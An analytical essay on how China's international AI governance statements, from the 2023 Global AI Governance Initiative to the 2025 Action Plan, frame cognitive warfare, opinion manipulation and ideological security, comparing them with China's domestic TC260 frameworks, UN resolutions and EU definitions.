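# How China's international AI governance statements frame information and ideological risks

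## What Chinese policy means by cognitive and ideological risk

China has made a series of proposals to other governments on how to manage artificial intelligence (AI), starting with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023. A Chinese-sponsored UN General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries followed in July 2024, and a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Chinese officials have also presented the country's views at the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023.

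In domestic policy, Chinese regulators treat AI's power to shape what people believe as a security risk. Their public documents refer to "cognitive risks", "cognitive warfare" and "ideological security". It is less clear how much of this concern appears in China's international statements, and in what words. Answering that requires first understanding what the terms mean in domestic policy.

The two most important institutions are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the Foreign Ministry. The CAC makes the domestic rules, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It oversees a standards body, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). Alex Colville of the China Media Project explains that TC260's job is to turn policy from the top into instructions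 that industry can follow. The Foreign Ministry's diplomats negotiate at the United Nations and need other governments to agree with them, so language that is useful to a domestic regulator may make it harder for them to win votes.

### Four terms and two kinds of harm

"Information content security" is the broadest of the terms. In Chinese usage it covers both protecting content from theft, leaks and tampering and ensuring that whatever circulates meets the country's political, legal and moral standards. The second task is much broader than fact-checking. The political core of this second task is "ideological security" (意识形态安全), which means protecting the Communist Party's official values and political authority from challenge.

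"Cognitive risks" are risks that AI will distort what people know, believe and value. One of them is "cognitive warfare", an organised attempt, usually by a foreign power, to change how a population thinks.

This vocabulary combines two distinct harms, one to people's judgment and one to the Party's authority. People reason worse when they mistake a fabricated video for a real one or see only opinions like their own. True content can threaten the Party's authority without harming anyone's judgment. For example, Chinese censors suppress accurate accounts of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, even though these accounts leave readers better informed. A chatbot that invents a drug dosage, on the other hand, misleads its user without damaging the Party. Many cases involve both harms. Researchers at the China Media Project who tested Chinese models found it easy to get politically forbidden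 output, and gave the example of an iFLYTEK model that hallucinated while discussing Tiananmen.

Chinese scholars use "cognitive" in different ways, but rivalry between states is a common theme. In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* ("The impact of generative AI on international security"), Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025) argue that generative AI affects relations between countries through cognitive warfare. In their view, the tools make every international actor's campaigns more effective by producing large volumes of persuasive material quickly and cheaply. The tools also remove the limits of human writing, so messages can evolve fast and cause lasting pollution of the information people rely on. They expect deeper division between states and a higher risk of conflict. Jia teaches at China Foreign Affairs University, which belongs to the Foreign Ministry, so the concept is familiar in diplomatic circles.

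Work from the security services' side is more confrontational. In *认知域的智能博弈* ("Intelligent competition in the cognitive domain"), He Ganrui and Li Yongnan (2026), of the national security school at the People's Public Security University, frame the subject as a contest between intelligence services. They also say that research on cognitive security is fragmented and that its governance proposals are hard to put into practice. By contrast, Guo Jianan (2026), in *生成式人工智能的内容安全风险* ("Content security risks of generative AI"), starts from the technology, arguing that opaque models and uncontrollable outputs lead to false information, polluted sources, stronger bias and the quiet embedding of power. Guo's proposed remedies include algorithm audits and better user education, which address poor judgment more than political dissent.

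### The legal duty to uphold "core socialist values"

China's binding rules on generative AI focus on values and public order. The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by the CAC and six other agencies in July 2023 and in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires those who provide or use these services to uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve values, which includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. It bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, damages the country's image or promotes separatism. It also bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, pornography and false and harmful information. A true statement can therefore still break the law on several of these grounds.

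*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) identifies two types of sensitive service: those with "public opinion attributes", such as forums and blogs, and those with "social mobilization capabilities", which could encourage or organise collective action. Their providers must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. These services face extra scrutiny because of their possible effect on the public as a political body, regardless of their error rates.

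TC260 then published standards detailing how to build a "clean" training dataset, which the China Media Project describes as one with all sensitive political content removed. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China followed with a full national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and has applied since 1 November 2025. In a note to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models. Standards for labelling AI-generated content are also in effect.

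China still has no single AI law, so a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public in 2026 works under the 2023 measures and a growing body of standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for the country's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as secondary concerns.

### Where the Framework puts belief

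The language of cognitive risk comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a non-binding catalogue released that September that pairs AI risks with technical and administrative countermeasures. It divides the risks into two groups. "Inherent" risks come from models, data and computing systems. Risks "in AI applications" come from use and fall under four headings: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical.

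"Ideological security" appears once, in the first item under cyberspace risks, "information and content safety". TC260 warns there that AI-generated content can spread falsehood, bias and private information, and so threaten citizens' lives and property, national security and ideological security. The Party's concern with ideology is listed among risks that most foreign regulators would recognise.

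"Cognitive risks" is a separate heading with two items. The first is the "information cocoon", the Chinese counterpart of the filter bubble. AI systems can collect data on users' needs, intentions and habits, and even on "mainstream public awareness" over a period, and then feed people more of what already suits them. The second is cognitive warfare, which covers fake news, images and video, terrorist and extremist propaganda, and interference in other countries' internal affairs and harm to their sovereignty. The wording on interference and sovereignty closely follows the Initiative. This item also includes a warning that social media bots can gain "discourse power and agenda-setting power", the ability to decide what people talk about and in whose terms.

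The Framework lists a related concern under ethical risks, that AI may transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" and so unsettle the social order. This is its clearest example of treating a shift in belief as a risk even without lies or manipulation, since people may change their minds simply because the economy changes.

TC260's countermeasures are more modest than the risks it describes. For information and content safety, it prescribes a protection mechanism to stop outsiders from interfering with a model while it runs, so that its outputs stay reliable. This would do little about accurate but politically unacceptable answers, which the 2023 measures already cover. Against information cocoons, TC260 asks for strict limits on systems that mine people's queries to profile their identity, preferences and "personal mindset". It proposes the same limits against cognitive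 warfare, along with technical means to spot untruthful outputs, legal regulation of those outputs by the authorities, and more research on detecting AI-generated content.

Broader measures support these, including labels that let users trace the source of content, registration of powerful systems, and public education. The Framework calls for international cooperation on AI safety through the UN, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies, but only in general terms. It does not propose that states agree on limits to cognitive warfare.

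### What changed in versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0 of the framework came out on 15 September 2025. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the new version keeps the first edition's structure and adds a third branch, "derivative" risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment. It also introduces five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.

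Content control stayed in place, and Sheehan and Singer still find an "unwavering focus" on information content risks. The evidence that the cognitive items also stayed is less direct. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which the CAC published on its website. Wang says the new branch goes beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation", which suggests that both topics remained on the established list. It is unclear whether TC260 kept the word "warfare", since "confrontation" may be Wang's own choice.

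The additions are easier to trace, and several concern the individual mind. Jiang quotes a warning that products built on human-like interaction can make users emotionally dependent and in turn shape their behaviour. Sheehan and Singer point to another warning, that reliance on AI could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". Neither risk necessarily involves a foreign adversary or has much to do with the Party's authority. The passage on the traditional social order also remains, now as a derivative risk.

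The newest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), begins its application risks with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), followed by robots and other embodied AI, then cyberattacks. The first version began with information and content safety. The new edition's model risks still include attackers tricking a system into producing "illegal information", a category that Chinese law defines partly by politics, and its passage on robots mentions emotional dependence and manipulation. The opening principles no longer include the 2024 commitment to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", but national security remains a ground for prompt action, now alongside threats to the survival and development of humanity.

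### A domestic document in two languages

TC260 issued all three versions with an official English text. In the first, it said the document was meant to implement the Initiative and promote consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and others. China therefore does not hide the terms "ideological security" and "cognitive warfare" from foreigners, so concealment is a poor explanation if a diplomatic text omits them.

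Yet Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, judge version 2.0 to be mainly a domestic document. They accept that the English translation, the reference to the Initiative and the calls to share information on threats suggest an international purpose, but they point to the standards work that each version led to in China. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards soon took effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer also note that the CAC presented version 2.0 at its annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly met the following week and China launched a different proposal there, on international cooperation in applying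 AI.

It matters whom a document was written for, because one written for Chinese engineers and ministries is more likely to reveal what officials actually worry about, while one written for foreigners might be mostly for show. The record of standards is better evidence of the intended readers than the venue is, because a regulator with its own annual event would probably announce its work there whoever it was writing for.

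The release of version 3.0 is consistent with their reading but does not settle the question. The CAC guided the drafting, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and TC260 presented the framework at the opening of Cybersecurity Week on 14 September 2026. In an interview for CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a guide without legal force that regulators can still use as a ruler to measure companies. By contrast, Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped draft it, presented China's approach as a practical reference for global governance and stressed support for AI capacity in the Global South in CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

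These aims are compatible, because Chinese officials can write rules for their own industry and then offer them abroad as an example, which is roughly how Sheehan and Singer describe the document's international role. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, expected a similar division of labour in 2025, with the CAC keeping to its domestic system and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed that year, representing China and its partners internationally. No foreign government has had to agree to the Framework. Foreign delegates can ignore the words "ideological security" in TC260's English text, but if the words appeared in a draft resolution, China would need those delegates to consent, or at least not to object.

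Four questions make it possible to compare the Framework with the texts that China has put to other governments.

1. Does the text mention the manipulation of belief? Version 1.0 does so explicitly under cognitive warfare, and more loosely under information cocoons.
2. Who is the threat? In the Framework it may be a foreign state, a company that profiles its users, a criminal or extremist group, or a faulty model.
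3. What does the text protect? The candidates are a person's judgment, social order, a state's sovereignty and the Party's authority, and version 1.0 has room for all of them.
4. Who should act? At home the work falls to developers, service providers and users, under the eye of regulators. An international text has to assign it to governments, to companies or to the United Nations, or else leave it to no one in particular.

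## The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative: manipulating opinion as a breach of sovereignty

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. He was giving the opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The short text has a preamble and eleven principles on subjects from military AI to privacy. The second principle is the sovereignty clause.

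China's Foreign Ministry did little at first to draw attention to the Initiative's clause on manipulating public opinion. On launch day, its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) listed five "core components": people-centred AI, equal rights to develop it, risk testing, widely agreed rules with a role for the UN, and help for developing countries. The summary did not mention public opinion.

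In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang saw the clause on manipulating public opinion as reflecting the same fear of losing control that Chinese policymakers had expressed after ChatGPT's release. Huang also pointed to a change since July 2023, when China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI rules should suit each country's own conditions. Three months later, the Initiative made national sovereignty a separate principle.

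### The clause, phrase by phrase

In its official English version, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that countries should respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws" when supplying them with AI products and services. In the next sentence, China opposes using AI to manipulate opinion and spread false information, to meddle in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order", or to endanger their sovereignty.

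The Initiative treats the manipulation of belief only as something that happens to the public as a whole. It has no equivalent of the Framework's information cocoon and does not address emotional dependence or weakened reasoning.

The grammar affects who can commit the wrong. In English, the four purposes form a flat list and "manipulating public opinion" has no country attached to it, so a literal reader could apply it to a government's treatment of its own people. The Chinese punctuation makes that reading harder. It joins "manipulate opinion" to "spread false information" with the special comma Chinese uses between list items, then puts an ordinary comma before "interfere in other countries' internal affairs". The natural reading is that manipulation is the means and interference is the offence. The opening sentence, about supplying AI abroad, supports this reading.

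On that reading, the clause covers a state or company in one country that wrongs another state, but not a government that uses AI on its own citizens. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) reports that the Communist Party uses large language models at home to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance. The vocabulary reflects the same division, since the clause speaks of foreigners manipulating opinion (舆论, *yulun*), while the Party calls its own steering of what people in China hear "guidance of opinion" (舆论导向). Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, calls this guidance a core design requirement for Chinese AI.

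The clause protects more than territory or elections. Chinese officials use "social system" (社会制度) for a country's basic political and economic order, such as socialism or capitalism. The term appears again in the Initiative's fourth principle, which gives all countries equal rights to AI whatever their size, strength or social system. In China, the social system includes rule by the Communist Party. The clause therefore covers much of what Chinese officials call ideological security in domestic policy, without using the phrase. "Social order" is broader still, because many kinds of speech can disturb it, including accurate news of a scandal. The clause only indirectly protects people's ability to judge what is true.

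The clause is weakest on who should act. Suppliers have to obey local law, but on manipulation the clause only states China's opposition. It does not define manipulation, name anyone to judge a complaint or set a penalty. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies presents this looseness as a strength in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* ("Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance", 2024), a collection of Chinese scholars' essays on the Initiative. Lu calls the Initiative a non-binding, open framework that sets only a bottom line and lets countries adapt the rest to their circumstances.

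### What the English version leaves out

The ministry's Chinese text is sharper than its English one in at least four places, two of them in the sovereignty clause.

| Subject | Chinese text, translated literally | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | using an "advantage in AI technology" (人工智能技术优势) | using "AI technologies" |
| Supplying AI abroad | respect sovereignty, obey local law and "accept the legal jurisdiction of other countries" (接受他国法律管辖) | respect sovereignty and obey local law |
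| Other countries' AI development | "maliciously obstruct" (恶意阻挠) | "obstruct" |
| The global AI supply chain | "maliciously cut off" (恶意阻断) | "disrupting" |

The word "advantage" in the Chinese text makes the likely offender a country that leads in AI, which in October 2023 meant chiefly the United States. Without that word, the offender could be anyone who uses AI to manipulate opinion, including a small state or a troll farm with a free chatbot. By the same logic, the Chinese wording now also applies to China, which makes many of the world's most widely used open models.

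The missing phrase about jurisdiction has more legal content. A company can follow a country's laws as it understands them while denying that the country's courts or regulators have power over it, but not if it has accepted their jurisdiction. Requiring companies to accept jurisdiction would bind Chinese exporters as much as American ones, and would help any government trying to hold a foreign AI company accountable.

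Beijing may have softened the English on purpose, since all four changes make the text milder and Chinese officials have used the harsher language in English elsewhere. Huang quotes a Chinese position paper from November 2022 that denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. TC260 later kept the adverb in the English version of the Framework, warning that certain countries may "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain".

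But the English Initiative still criticises "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which American officials would have recognised as a complaint about their export controls on advanced chips. If the translators were trying to avoid offending Washington, this was the most obvious passage to soften. They also changed wording where nothing was at stake, turning "we reiterate" into "we call on". The word "advantage" is easy to drop by accident, as the rough English translation that accompanies the Chinese scholars' essays omits it too. However, that translation keeps the phrase on jurisdiction, and a whole phrase with its own legal meaning is harder to overlook than one noun. If any of the four cuts was deliberate, the removal of the jurisdiction phrase is the most likely.

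China sent the milder English text to the United Nations. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative to the General Assembly, and the UN issued it a week later as document A/78/565. Its sovereignty clause matches the ministry's English word for word and omits the references to advantage and jurisdiction. The UN lists English as the document's original language. Delegates who worked from this version saw a general objection to AI manipulation, with less indication of whom China had in mind.

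### The same words in the Framework

Eleven months after the Initiative's launch, TC260 reused the clause in the Framework's item on cognitive warfare, which lists internal affairs, "social systems, and social order" and sovereignty in the same order. The item's references to terrorism, extremism and organised crime come from the Initiative's next principle, which covers misuse of AI by such groups. The borrowing is unsurprising because TC260 wrote the Framework to implement the Initiative.

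The diplomatic wording came first, and the domestic regulator's committee, TC260, later adopted it. The diplomats were therefore not disguising the domestic idea of cognitive warfare for foreign audiences. TC260 added the label "cognitive warfare" and the warning that AI can shape "public values and cognitive thinking", neither of which has a counterpart in the Initiative. Both texts condemn the same conduct, but only the domestic one explains what that conduct does to people's minds.

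The CAC, which oversees TC260, published the Initiative on launch day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Initiative*. This shows an institutional link from the start, but it does not prove that the CAC helped write the Initiative.

Much of the language is older than either document. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) traces it to Russian submissions to the UN in 1999. These listed among the main threats the use of information to undermine the "political, economic and social system of other States", and also "domination or control in the information area", which is similar to the technological advantage in the Chinese clause. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group led by China and Russia, included these ideas in its agreements, and its members then included them in a code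 of conduct on information security that they proposed at the UN in 2011 and again in 2015. One of the agenda items under which China circulated the Initiative, on information technology and international security, has the same title as a resolution that Russia first introduced in 1998.

This history makes it less likely that the clause was mainly a reaction to generative AI. Chatbots may have made the worry more urgent, as Huang suggests, but Beijing already had diplomatic language for it that focused on states and their political systems.

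### "Ideological lines"

The word "ideological" appears once in the Initiative, in the fourth principle, where China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. Ideology here is a bad reason for excluding others, which is almost the opposite of its role in China's domestic policy, where it is something valuable that the state must protect.

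The target is the United States and its partners. In a July 2023 Security Council speech, Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive small clubs in pursuit of technological hegemony. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the Initiative's passage a thinly veiled attack on Washington, meant to discredit its restrictions on chips. Lu's list of these clubs includes AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States; the US-EU Trade and Technology Council; a US-India AI initiative; and a working group on AI and human rights in the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of governments that support internet freedom.

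That last example shows how the passage on ideological lines supports the sovereignty clause. Lu cites a coalition for online freedom, which its members see as defending universal rights, as an exclusive group organised around Western values. If other governments accept that description, objections to China's political controls on AI start to look like ideological discrimination, and the controls themselves fall under each country's right to its own social system. Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, another contributor to the essay collection, makes the second point directly, saying that how a country governs AI falls under its own sovereign jurisdiction.

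Still, the complaint about access has a real basis, because export controls keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and a government could resent that without wanting to censor anything. The launch-day summary included the passage against drawing ideological lines but omitted the sovereignty clause, which suggests that the ministry emphasized access more that day.

### Would the clause legitimise censorship?

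Wang objects that rules like this one make it normal for cross-border digital services to put state authority ahead of international human rights standards. The clause's two sentences are dangerous in combination. Suppose a government bans discussion of a massacre. A foreign AI company that respects the clause has to comply with the ban. If it refuses and its chatbot describes the massacre accurately, the government can call the answer manipulation of opinion and a threat to social order. Accuracy does not protect the company, because the Initiative does not define manipulation and people can manipulate others with true statements. The Initiative mentions privacy, discrimination and the "rights and interests of humanity", but not freedom of expression or access to information.

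McKune raised an earlier form of this objection against the 2015 code of conduct. Its sponsors cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but focused on the paragraph that allows states to restrict expression. The UN Human Rights Committee requires such restrictions to be necessary and proportionate, and warns that the exception must not become the norm. The Initiative places even fewer limits on censorship, since it refers only to applicable international law in general.

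Some Chinese writing on foreign interference suggests that the worry is realistic. In *America's Cognitive Warfare Against China*, Crain introduces a 2023 article by the Chinese scholars Guo Yonghu and Zhang Hanyu, who accuse the United States of using cognitive warfare to damage China's ideological education, political security and social stability. They list "anti-China journalism" and biased official rhetoric among the American methods, alongside propaganda and direct interference. Someone who holds this view could invoke the clause against a critical newspaper article. Guo and Zhang's view of China as the target of a campaign also helps explain why Beijing wants such a clause.

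Defenders of the clause can reply that many governments, including China's critics, oppose foreign manipulation of opinion. The European Union's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, runs the EU's system for countering it. The service's fourth threat report, EEAS (2026), defines foreign information manipulation and interference as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that can harm "values, procedures and political processes". The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and those responsible may be states or others, including their proxies.

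The Chinese and European positions have much in common. Both cover conduct that breaks no law, and the European term "values" is hardly more precise than the Chinese term "social order". Both also leave out what governments do to their own citizens, because they are about foreign interference.

The Initiative and the European definition differ in how they identify an offence. EEAS analysts look at behaviour, such as networks of fake accounts, and an incident requires an intent to deceive. An accurate, openly published report would not qualify, even if it upset a government. The Europeans also have a term for the opposite abuse, "transnational information suppression", in which states use censorship and surveillance to keep unwelcome information from spreading. The Initiative has no such category, and it adds a duty to obey local law that the European definition does not include.

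The reply therefore shows that the concern is legitimate and widely shared, but it does not resolve the objection that a government could interpret the clause's undefined terms broadly. A definition based on deception would resolve much of that objection.

The clause is likely to give governments that want to censor a more respectable argument, but they did not need the Initiative to start censoring. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, criticises Beijing's state-centred approach but observes that internet shutdowns and content blocking have also spread in democracies such as India and Indonesia, mostly for domestic reasons. Basu adds that developing countries have not fully accepted China's vision, and that many also value human rights safeguards.

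### China's own conduct

Some evidence of Chinese operations that would breach the clause comes from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which publishes reports on accounts it has banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), released in February, describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026), the user asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. The plan involved spreading negative comments and attacking Takaichi's position on immigration. ChatGPT refused. CyberScoop reports that the user returned weeks later with prompts indicating that the operation had gone ahead anyway.

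The same account used ChatGPT to edit regular reports on "cyber special operations" that targeted public opinion in China and abroad. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such activity, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

If the account is right, an official of one state tried to use AI to turn another country's public against its leader, which is close to a textbook violation. The evidence is limited to one user's prompts and uploaded reports, as OpenAI interpreted them. It does not show who ordered the campaign or how much AI contributed after ChatGPT refused to plan it.

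In a second case, the use of AI is clearer but the link to the state is weaker. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese and hid their location. They used ChatGPT to produce short comments and political cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy, to edit work reports and to help design systems for monitoring social media. OpenAI judged that the accounts probably originated in China. The campaign's subject is awkward for Beijing because the Initiative condemns both American technology restrictions and the use of AI to manipulate opinion, and these users apparently used AI to manipulate opinion about the restrictions. However, OpenAI has a commercial interest in American technology policy, so it is not a neutral observer.

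European data suggest the same, but with a smaller role for China than for Russia. EEAS investigators recorded 540 incidents in 2025 and attributed 29% to Russia and 6% (about 32) to China. About a quarter of all the incidents involved AI. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, says AI is now "fully embedded" in both countries' operations. The investigators caution that their sample does not cover every region or language and may not be representative.

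Beijing would read the clause as excluding some conduct that critics would call manipulation. The Lowy Institute says China used AI to sway opinion in Taiwan's January 2024 election. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so in its view no other country's sovereignty was involved.

Exported models raise a different problem. Wang cites a China Media Project study of a Ugandan chatbot built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The clause treats the government as the injured party, but Uganda's government had little reason to complain about a chatbot that gave Ugandan users a slanted picture of their own politics.

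Beijing does not seem to have replied publicly to the Takaichi report. Its general position is to oppose such interference by anyone. In an earlier statement that McKune quotes, China said that "no country shall use the Internet to interfere in other countries' internal affairs". McKune also found that Chinese officials often answered allegations of cyber espionage by citing the code of conduct they had sponsored, as if sponsoring it proved their good faith. They could cite the Initiative in the same way, but it offers little to Japan or any other target because it provides no way to investigate a complaint.

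## The 2024 UN resolution and the 2025 Action Plan: what was left out, and why

China's next two major texts on AI, the UN resolution of July 2024 and the Action Plan of July 2025, do not mention disinformation, the manipulation of public opinion or ideology. Both focus on helping poorer countries use and build AI. Chinese diplomats had to negotiate the resolution with all UN members, whereas China controlled the drafting of the Action Plan, so comparing the two helps explain why the Initiative's language disappeared.

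### What the General Assembly agreed

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is a non-binding resolution that covers only the "non-military domain". "Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping countries acquire infrastructure, skills and institutions. Most of the resolution's fifteen paragraphs deal with funding, training, technology transfer and joint research.

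The only general statement about harmful use is in the preamble, where the Assembly recognises that "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". It gives as examples systems without adequate safeguards and uses inconsistent with international law. This wording is broad enough to cover both a foreign propaganda campaign and a badly tested medical device.

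The resolution mentions human rights much more often. The Assembly recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, twice calls for "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights", and in paragraph 3 stresses the need to respect "human rights and fundamental freedoms".

Paragraph 7 comes closest to addressing belief. It encourages governments to "promote, protect and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity", with attention to multilingual training data for large language models, and to counter racism, discrimination and algorithmic bias. A model trained mainly on English text may work badly in Lao or Swahili, and may also carry the assumptions of English-speaking writers. Some governments would see those assumptions as political influence, but the paragraph treats the issue as one of fairness and language coverage.

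### How the draft lost its sovereignty language

China began with a different text. *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* (Lynch, 2024) describes a draft, circulated in May, that applied "sovereign equality" and "non-interference in internal affairs" to AI. Under the draft, technology companies were to respect "the sovereignty of other States and their national legislation" when supplying them with AI, wording nearly identical to the first sentence of the Initiative's sovereignty clause. The draft also criticised "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions, and did not mention human rights.

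American and European delegates objected that the draft was unbalanced because it neglected human rights. The United States also said it would oppose any language that challenged its right to impose sanctions. China had hoped for a vote in late May, but the talks continued into June. According to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), there were four rounds of consultations with member states.

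By the time China and 27 other countries tabled the text on 25 June, the sovereignty wording had been removed and the human rights language added. The complaint about sanctions seems to survive only as a warning in the preamble that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. The United States could accept this wording without conceding that its export controls were illegal.

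The first sponsors were mostly developing countries, including Algeria, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. Russia was not among them but had helped with the drafting. According to the UN Security Council's record of a December 2024 meeting, its ambassador said Russia took part through a like-minded group that China had set up. Russia's role makes the absence of the sovereignty clause's vocabulary more striking, because Russia had introduced much of that vocabulary to the UN.

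The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 July 2024, with more than 140 co-sponsors. Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reported that the United States was among them and called the text largely symbolic. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the Americans for their "positive role". At the same appearance, he attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI.

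### The American resolution was more explicit

Three months earlier, the Assembly had adopted a US-led resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also without a vote. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that American diplomats had worked since December to win China's support and had taken comments from 120 countries. China joined the sponsors only at the last minute.

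The two texts share a good deal of wording, which makes the differences easy to see.

| Subject | US-led resolution, March 2024 | China-led resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Results of "improper or malicious" AI | A list that includes discrimination, accidents, rights violations and damage to "information integrity and access to information" | "potential risks and challenges" |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or labels to help users "identify information manipulation" | No provision |
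| Media and information literacy | Encourages more of it | No provision, only general training and education |
| Human rights | General commitments, and a call to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | General commitments only |
| Language and culture | "advance, protect and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity" | "promote, protect and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity" |

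The July resolution reuses wording from the American resolution of March. Its sentence on "improper or malicious" AI begins with the same words but omits the list of harms. Paragraph 7 also comes from the American resolution, so its language on cultural diversity is weak evidence of a specifically Chinese concern.

The American resolution of March 2024 handles manipulation very differently from the Initiative. Its remedies are tools that let users judge where content came from, and it does not mention foreign interference or social order. It also pairs the integrity of information with access to it, which leaves room to treat censorship as a harm. China co-sponsored the resolution, even though the Initiative contains no similar language.

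The July resolution may have left out the points on information because its preamble reaffirms the March resolution, which had already made them. Fu called the two texts complementary and described the American text from March as "more general".

### The Action Plan: diversity, safety and sovereignty

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is broader than the resolution. Its thirteen points cover infrastructure, open-source software, energy, technical standards and the use of AI in public services, as well as safety. Three of the points touch on matters close to cognitive or ideological risk.

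Point 6 of the 2025 Action Plan, on data, calls for more varied training material, an end to discrimination and bias, and action to "promote, protect, and preserve the diversity of the AI ecosystem and human civilization". The 2024 UN resolution uses the same three verbs, but applies them to culture rather than civilisation.

The change from "cultural" to "civilization" first appeared in Chinese. In September 2024 China issued a plan for carrying out the UN resolution. Its Chinese text promised to preserve the "diversity of civilisations" (文明多样性), but the English version used the familiar UN phrase "cultural diversity". The 2025 Action Plan uses "civilization" in both languages.

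The distinction matters because the Chinese idea of diversity of civilisations covers a country's political path as well as its language and art. A government could use it to argue that a chatbot should reflect official values. Russia's ambassador went some way towards that argument at the Security Council in December 2024, when he said AI systems must take account of "each civilization", in line with its history, identity and traditions. Point 6 does not go that far. Its context is training data and bias, and many countries have good practical reasons to want models that work in their own languages.

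Point 10, on safety, calls for risk assessments, emergency response, data protection and more interpretable models. It addresses deliberate harm only in general terms, and recommends that governments explore ways to trace AI services "to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies". Chinese regulators use labels to trace AI-generated content within China, and point 10 may include something similar, but it does not mention content.

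Point 11 supports a global digital system that respects "national sovereignty and developmental differences". In the Initiative, sovereignty was something that AI manipulation could violate, but here it limits what international rules can require of governments. A state could cite point 11 to defend its censorship laws, but the point would be of little use in a complaint about a foreign influence campaign.

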